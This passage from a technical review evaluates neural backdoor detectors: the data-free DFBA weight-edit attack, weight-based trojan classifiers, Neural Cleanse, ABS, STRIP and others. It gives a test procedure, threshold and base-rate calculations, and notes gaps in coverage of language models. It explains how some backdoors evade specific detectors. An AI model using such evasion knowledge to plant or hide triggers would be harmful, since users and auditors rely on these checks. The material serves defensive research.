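The DFBA attack needs no training data and places its backdoor in a single channel (one feature map) of each layer of a convolutional network. Tajalli and colleagues found that it worked on every triggered image in all four of their datasets. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model classified 94.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.7% for a clean model. They could not calculate a silhouette score because there were no poisoned training samples to measure.

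The table gives the largest trigger-activated change and the largest channel bound measured in a ResNet18 model, with the ranges for nine other attacks. Trigger-activated change is how much the trigger alters a channel's activation. The channel bound is an upper limit on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input.

| Dataset | Trigger-activated change, other attacks | Trigger-activated change, DFBA | Channel bound, clean model | Channel bound, other attacks | Channel bound, DFBA |
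|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2–14 | 413 | 6.1 | 3–11 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1–21 | 413 | 4.9 | 4–9 | 17.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10–39 | 959 | 4.2 | 4–8 | 21.2 |
| Imagenette | 0.4–64 | 959 | 5.3 | 3–9 | 18.7 |

The trigger-activated change is large, but a defender cannot measure it without the trigger. Its size also depends on the architecture. For DFBA, it was only 5.7 in a VGG16 model trained on CIFAR-10.

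The channel bound is more useful because it does not require the trigger, and it was also more consistent. In the four ResNet18 and three VGG16 models, DFBA's bound was between 2.7 and 5.1 times that of a clean model. The defender still needs clean models of the same architecture to know what is normal, and has to look at individual channels because averaging can hide a large change in one of them. In a layer with 512 channels, a change of 413 in one channel adds only 0.8 to the average. Tajalli and colleagues also tried a measure that averages over the last convolutional layer, and DFBA scored lower on it than an ordinary patch attack did on CIFAR-10.

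ABS could use this signal because it stimulates every neuron without needing a trigger, so it should flag such an influential channel as a candidate. Inverting the trigger may be harder, because gradient descent has no slope to follow if the channel stays at zero on clean pictures and small variations of them. Neural Cleanse could have the same problem, even though DFBA's trigger changes a CIFAR-10 picture about as much as a small patch does. These predictions are based on how the scanners work, not on test results.

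### Detection from weights alone

A detector can also learn from many models what a backdoor does to the weights, without running the models on any pictures. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained such a detector for each architecture:

1. Collect clean and backdoored models of the same architecture.
2. If they all started from the same pretrained model, subtract its weights from theirs.
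3. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation.
4. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean models from backdoored ones, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the model is backdoored.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve for this method and for the best competing entry in six TrojAI rounds.

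| Round | Task | Weights alone | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the test models came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. The method did little better than guessing, and the only entry with an area above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion. Weight analysis is therefore risky when the defender does not know what kind of backdoor to expect.

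The method can sometimes handle an unfamiliar trigger. Huster and colleagues trained it on small clothing-image models with one trigger and tested it on models with another, and the area under the curve was between 0.83 and 1.00. These models had started from random weights, so the same position in two weight lists could refer to unrelated neurons, even if the networks computed the same function. The researchers therefore had to sort the values in each block by size first. Without sorting, the area was between 0.45 and 0.63. But sorting made detection worse in round 11, where the models shared a pretrained starting point.

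The defender also needs about 50 labelled models of the right architecture. Simpler measures need fewer examples but perform poorly on ordinary backdoors. In round 11, the average size of a model's weights predicted a backdoor no better than chance. A classifier that used the size of each block separately was right 64% of the time.

Huster and colleagues do not report separate results for hijacked models or for attacks like DFBA. A classifier trained on models backdoored through poisoned data might not recognise the single altered channel that DFBA leaves in each layer, so the channel bound would be a useful additional check.

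### Verdict on each detector

The entries for direct changes to weights are inferences, except that activation clustering and spectral signatures certainly lack the data they need.

| Detector | Neuron hijacking | Backdoor written into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detected both face models in its developers' tests but missed the age model. Retraining is a safer repair than pruning. | Might find a small patch, but the search may get no guidance from clean pictures. |
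| ABS | Detected all three models. Likely to fail if no single neuron can activate the backdoor. | Stimulation should expose an unusually influential channel, but trigger inversion may fail. |
| EX-RAY | No separate result. It could wrongly clear a model if the attacker chose neurons that normally separate the classes. | Depends on the first scanner finding a trigger. |
| STRIP | Likely to work if the trigger survives blending, but the main tests used poisoned models, not hijacked ones. | Likely to work under the same condition. |
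| Activation clustering | Cannot help, because the defender has no poisoned training samples. | Cannot help, because no poisoned training samples exist. |
| Spectral signatures | Cannot help, for the same reason. | Cannot help, for the same reason. |

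## Testing a detector before relying on it

Published results come from particular networks, datasets and settings that a defender's own model will rarely match. A defender can use these results to choose which weaknesses to test for, but not to predict a detector's error rates on a new model.

Abad and colleagues found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defences in their review on the small datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. Most papers used three datasets and no more than five attacks, and none of the five most popular attacks dates from after 2021. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which good results on small datasets rarely carried over to ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift, which screens data before training, kept attack success at 1% or less and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. The other defences either left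 the backdoor working or ruined the model's clean accuracy.

Three other projects compared many defences under shared conditions. *TrojanZoo* is a software platform with eight attacks and 14 defences. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides code for 16 attacks and 27 defences, and reports results from 11,492 evaluations. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which teams had to tell backdoored networks from clean ones.

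| Comparison | Which of the six detectors it includes |
|---|---|
| TrojanZoo | All except EX-RAY |
| BackdoorBench | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse, STRIP |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Neural Cleanse, ABS |
| Abad and colleagues' experiments | Spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse |

EX-RAY is in none of them, so most of the evidence for it comes from its developers.

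### A test procedure

The following steps test a model scanner:

1. Run the detector on a published model that it is known to classify correctly.
2. Train clean reference models with the architecture and data of the models to be scanned. Vary the training settings.
3. Obtain backdoored reference models that cover each trigger form and label rule.
4. Measure every backdoor's attack success rate, and set aside the models in which it does not work.
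5. Choose the alarm threshold using some of the clean models, and measure the false positive rate on the others.
6. Run the detector on the backdoored models without further tuning.
7. Repeat the test with models trained from new random seeds.
8. Report the misses separately for each combination of trigger and label rule.

To test STRIP, the defender still needs backdoored models, but the detector classifies clean and triggered pictures. To test activation clustering or spectral signatures, the defender has the detector classify the training samples, and should also retrain on the samples the detector keeps.

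The defender can download some backdoored models instead of creating them all. BackdoorBench's website has a collection, and Tajalli and colleagues have published backdoored ResNet18 models for three datasets. These models are most useful for checking the software in step 1, because they may differ from the defender's own models in architecture and data.

That check can prevent a wrong conclusion about the method. Mantas (2022), one of the competition's organisers, explained on the *Trojan Detection Challenge* forum that the team had rewritten Neural Cleanse for another software library. They had also adapted ABS, because the available code worked only with certain architectures, and they planned to ask the original developers whether the new versions were correct. A defender who has to adapt the code faces the same uncertainty, since a low score on unfamiliar models could come from a programming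 error.

### Training the reference models like the real ones

A detector can mistake an ordinary difference in training for a backdoor. Qiu and colleagues showed this with MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), which trains a classifier on the outputs of thousands of small clean and backdoored models. The classifier then scores each new model, and a high score indicates a backdoor.

The released code trained its test models for four epochs, or passes through the data. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean CIFAR-10 test models for eight epochs, the area under the ROC curve for patch triggers fell to almost 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The extra training had raised the clean models' scores until they resembled those of backdoored models.

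The effect was stronger with VGG11, a larger network. The area was 0.43 when clean and backdoored models were both trained for 50 epochs, but fell to 0.13 when the clean models were trained for 100. At 0.13, a clean model usually looked more suspicious than a backdoored one.

A buyer seldom knows how long the supplier trained a model, so the clean reference models should cover a range of plausible training lengths, batch sizes and types of data augmentation. If the detector's scores for clean models change a lot with these settings, the threshold has to be loose enough to pass all of them, and the detector will miss more backdoors.

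Detectors that learn from labelled models need another check. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, teams received 1,000 labelled networks to train their detectors. The backdoored networks had patch or blending triggers, and the organisers had trained them to resemble clean ones. The next table shows the area under the ROC curve in the main detection contest and in a final round with harder-to-detect backdoors.

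| Detector | Main contest | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |
| Winning entry | 0.9998 | 1.000 |

The winner of the main contest computed simple statistics from the weights in each layer and trained a small model on them for each kind of network. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may still easily find a backdoor that evades existing ones. But the winning entries were trained on networks with the same kinds of trigger as the test networks, while Neural Cleanse and ABS do not need labelled networks.

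Huster and colleagues' later weight classifier performed close to chance in a TrojAI round with unfamiliar triggers. A defender evaluating such a detector should therefore test it on at least one type of trigger left out of its training.

### Covering the attacks and confirming that they work

Combining three types of trigger (patches, blends and feature-space triggers) with three target rules (all-to-one, all-to-all and source-specific) gives nine kinds of backdoor, so ten models of each would make 90 backdoored models. If a scanner takes half an hour per model, as Neural Cleanse and ABS did in the TrojanZoo tests, scanning these and 100 clean models would take about four days on one graphics card. Models with hijacked neurons or altered weights are a further group, relevant to someone who buys models but not to someone who trains from scratch on their own data.

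If that is too much, it is better to test fewer similar attacks than to drop a combination. Abad and colleagues likewise recommend that papers cover different kinds of attack, dataset and architecture instead of just testing more of them. Plain patches should stay in the test even if the detector handles harder triggers. In Abad and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a defence called compatibility clustering left the BadNets patch working on 93.8% of triggered images.

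Step 4 is necessary because a failed backdoor can look like a well-hidden one. Tajalli and colleagues tested the Bpp attack on Imagenette at two poisoning rates and measured the distance between triggered and clean images inside the network. The distance was 1.34 at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 0.04 at 0.3%. However, the backdoor at 0.3% worked on just 1% of triggered images. Labeling this model clean is not a practical mistake, and counting it as a miss would understate the detector's ability.

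The same training recipe can also produce a strong or a weak backdoor depending on the random seed. When Tajalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with five different seeds, the success rate of the WaNet warp ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. For the patch, the blend and Bpp, it varied by less than half a percentage point. The defender therefore has to measure the attack's success rate on every model, even if the recipe has worked before.

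The required success rate is a judgement call, but the defender should choose it before running the detector. In one of their contests, Mazeika and colleagues accepted only backdoors that worked on more than 97% of triggered images. Tajalli and colleagues repeated their analysis twice, first without the backdoors that worked less than 60% of the time (15 of their 76 test cases), then without those that worked less than 80% of the time (25 cases). Their main conclusions did not change. Partly working backdoors are worth reporting separately, since an attacker may be satisfied with a success rate of 60%.

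The defender should also measure the attack's success rate according to the backdoor's label rule. For a source-specific backdoor, this includes measuring how often the trigger works on inputs from other classes, because several detectors depend on this leakage.

### Setting the threshold and counting errors

A defender should set the threshold using clean models only. A threshold chosen to best separate the clean reference models from the backdoored ones will suit the attacks in the reference set and may be wrong for others. Setting it on clean models fixes the false positive rate, and the defender can then measure how many of the backdoored models the detector misses at that rate.

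Qiu and colleagues found a more serious form of this problem in MNTD's code, which used the median score of the test models as the threshold. This makes sense only if half of those models are backdoored. Calculating the median also requires a set of test models, while a buyer may have only one. When the researchers used the median score of the training models instead, MNTD classified between 49.8% and 52.5% of the test models correctly, about as well as guessing would, since half were clean and half backdoored.

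MNTD's scores shifted between the training models and the test models. For one MNIST classifier, the median score was −4.69 for the training models and 15.70 for test models that included patch backdoors. With a threshold of −4.69, MNTD probably flagged almost every test model. The area under the ROC curve does not show such a shift because it depends only on how the test models rank against one another.

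A small set of clean models cannot establish a low false positive rate. If a detector flags none of ten clean models, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). This upper limit falls to 14% with 20 models, 5% with 60 and 1% with 300. The test must exclude any models the defender used to choose the threshold, since the threshold already fits those.

Both the clean and the backdoored models need to be retrained with new seeds to show whether a result depends on one particular model. Running a detector repeatedly on the same model shows how much the detector's random starting point affects the result. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, with a patch trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate after defence varied widely for more than half of them.

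Reporting one average over all attacks would hide the failures that matter most. In the TrojanZoo tests, STRIP had a false positive rate of 5% and caught the following shares of triggered inputs:

| Attack | Share caught by STRIP |
|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 7% |
| Attack designed to make triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network | 7% |
| Extra module added to the network | 10% |
| Neuron hijacking | 13% |
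| Trigger in a random position | 27% |
| Reflection of another image | 34% |
| Latent backdoor, designed to survive retraining | 91% |
| IMC, which adapts the trigger and the model to each other | 99% |

The average is 36%, but STRIP caught nearly everything from two attacks and did little better than random rejection on three others. The neuron hijacking result is also direct evidence against expecting STRIP to work on that attack, although Gao and colleagues had used STRIP to catch the same kind of trigger in models with poisoned training data. The 7% for an ordinary patch is another sign that STRIP's performance varies greatly between implementations and models.

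### How many flagged models are backdoored

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 models on a model-sharing site are backdoored. A scanner with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate would flag 18 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 clean models. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, about 16%, would be backdoored.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of backdoored models for each clean one:

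odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Here the odds before the scan are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A positive scan multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, giving 9 to 49. The table shows how the result changes for a detection rate of 90%.

| Share of models backdoored | False positive rate | Models flagged out of 1,000 | Share of flagged models that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
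| 2% | 10% | 116 | 16% |
| 2% | 5% | 67 | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 10% | 10% | 180 | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 500 | 90% |

The last row resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge, where half of the networks were backdoored. A flagged network there was far more likely to be backdoored than a flagged model on a site where almost all models are clean. When backdoors are rare, lowering the false positive rate helps much more than raising the detection rate. In the first row, for example, a perfect detection rate would add only two backdoored models to the 116 flagged.

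By the same calculation, if 2% of models were backdoored and ABS made errors at the rates measured on the patches in TrojAI's second round, about 5% of the models it flagged would be backdoored. Adding EX-RAY would raise that share to about 30%, but the combination would miss four more of the 20 backdoors.

In the original example, two of the 884 models that pass are backdoored, so the chance that a passed model has a backdoor is 0.2%, compared with 2% before the scan. This assumes that the 90% detection rate applies to the attacks actually present. If all 20 backdoors used an all-to-all rule and the scanner caught only 30% of them, 14 of the 896 models that pass would be backdoored. The chance would then be 1.6%, only slightly lower than before the scan.

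Nobody knows what share of downloaded models is backdoored, so a defender should repeat the calculation with several values. If most flags would be false at every value, the defender should check a flagged model further, such as by testing the inverted trigger on new pictures, before discarding it or accusing its supplier.

### What a second detector adds

A second detector with the same error rates could help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it misclassifies the same models as the first. The table continues the example of 1,000 models with 20 backdoors.

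| Rule for raising an alarm | If the two detectors' errors are unrelated | If their errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flag the model | 26 flagged, 16 of them backdoored | 116 flagged, 18 of them backdoored |
| Either detector flags the model | 206 flagged, 20 of them backdoored | 116 flagged, 18 of them backdoored |

If two scans make unrelated errors, requiring both to flag a backdoor removes 90% of the false alarms, while accepting a flag from either catches nearly every backdoor. Neither rule improves on a single scan when both scans make identical errors.

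Detectors that share an assumption are closer to the second case. Neural Cleanse and TABOR both search for small triggers, and in the TrojanZoo tests both averaged below the alarm level on the extra module and IMC attacks. Neural Cleanse had an average anomaly index of 0.04 on the extra module and 1.66 on IMC, while TABOR had 0.89 and 1.89. ABS, which starts from individual neurons, averaged 3.15 on IMC, so it could add something that TABOR could not. TrojanZoo has no ABS result for the extra module.

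False alarms can also overlap, as when ABS and Neural Cleanse both flagged the clean TrojAI model whose classes include two similar blue signs. Two detectors may therefore miss fairly different sets of backdoors but still share many false alarms.

Tajalli and colleagues' measurements are a reason to combine detectors that examine different kinds of evidence. Of the ten attacks they measured, Bpp left the smallest trace in the input pictures, Adap-Patch (a patch attack designed to weaken separation) in the network's internal features, and Grond, an attack that keeps the correct labels, in the network's weights.

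They also compared how the measures ranked the attacks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures rank the attacks identically, 0 that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. The average correlation within datasets was −0.28 between pictures and weights, −0.09 between pictures and features, and 0.42 between features and weights. An attack that barely changes the picture can therefore leave a large trace in the weights. Attacks that are hard to see in the features are somewhat more likely to be hard to see in the weights too.

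Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. After allowing for the dataset and how well each attack worked, they found that a defence's results were most closely related to the kind of trace it looks for. Results depended most on the change to the image for methods that reconstruct triggers, on separation in the features for methods that flag samples, and on the weights for pruning methods. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

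But a large trace does not guarantee detection. Most of these measurements require the trigger or a list of the poisoned samples, which a defender does not have. Only the channel bound described for DFBA can be computed from the weights alone.

A defender can use the reference models to check whether a second detector adds much to the first. Suppose the first detector misses 10 of 100 backdoored models, and the second catches 90% overall. If their errors were unrelated, the second would catch about nine of those ten. If it catches only one, it adds little despite its high overall rate. The defender should also count shared false alarms on clean models, and count shared misses separately for each attack type, since one type may account for all of them.

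### Vision transformers and language models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional image classifiers, especially ResNets. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them as a sequence, appear much less often. Abad and colleagues included one, and Mazeika and colleagues used them for the traffic-sign networks in the competition.

Results do not transfer reliably between convolutional networks and vision transformers. On CIFAR-100, the Trap and Replace defence cut average attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a vision transformer. Attacks can also fail to transfer. In Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, WaNet worked on 98.5% of triggered images in ResNet18 but only 22.1% in a small vision transformer, and Bpp fell from 99.8% to 3.5%. Backdoors in transformers may therefore seem hard to detect partly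 because some of them hardly work. The channel measurements do not apply to transformers, because they were designed for convolutional layers.

The large comparisons give no error rates for any of the six detectors on language models. TrojanZoo, the Trojan Detection Challenge, and the experiments by Abad and colleagues all used image classifiers. Abad and colleagues also sorted 160 defences by data type and found that 140 handled only one type, usually images, although text has received more attention since 2022.

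Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on film reviews, but their model only classified them as positive or negative. A model that writes text has no short list of labels for activation clustering to group samples by or for Neural Cleanse to search one at a time. Neural Cleanse also relies on changing pixels gradually, which is not possible with words, and STRIP would need another way to mix two inputs.

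Evidence is mixed on whether detectors made for images also work on text. Mazeika and colleagues cited earlier work in which such detectors did, but Reese and colleagues found in the TrojAI programme that methods that worked on images often failed on text. Mazeika and colleagues left language models out of the competition because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect backdoors in them. A defender with a language model would have to adapt the detector and then build the reference models without published results to compare them with.
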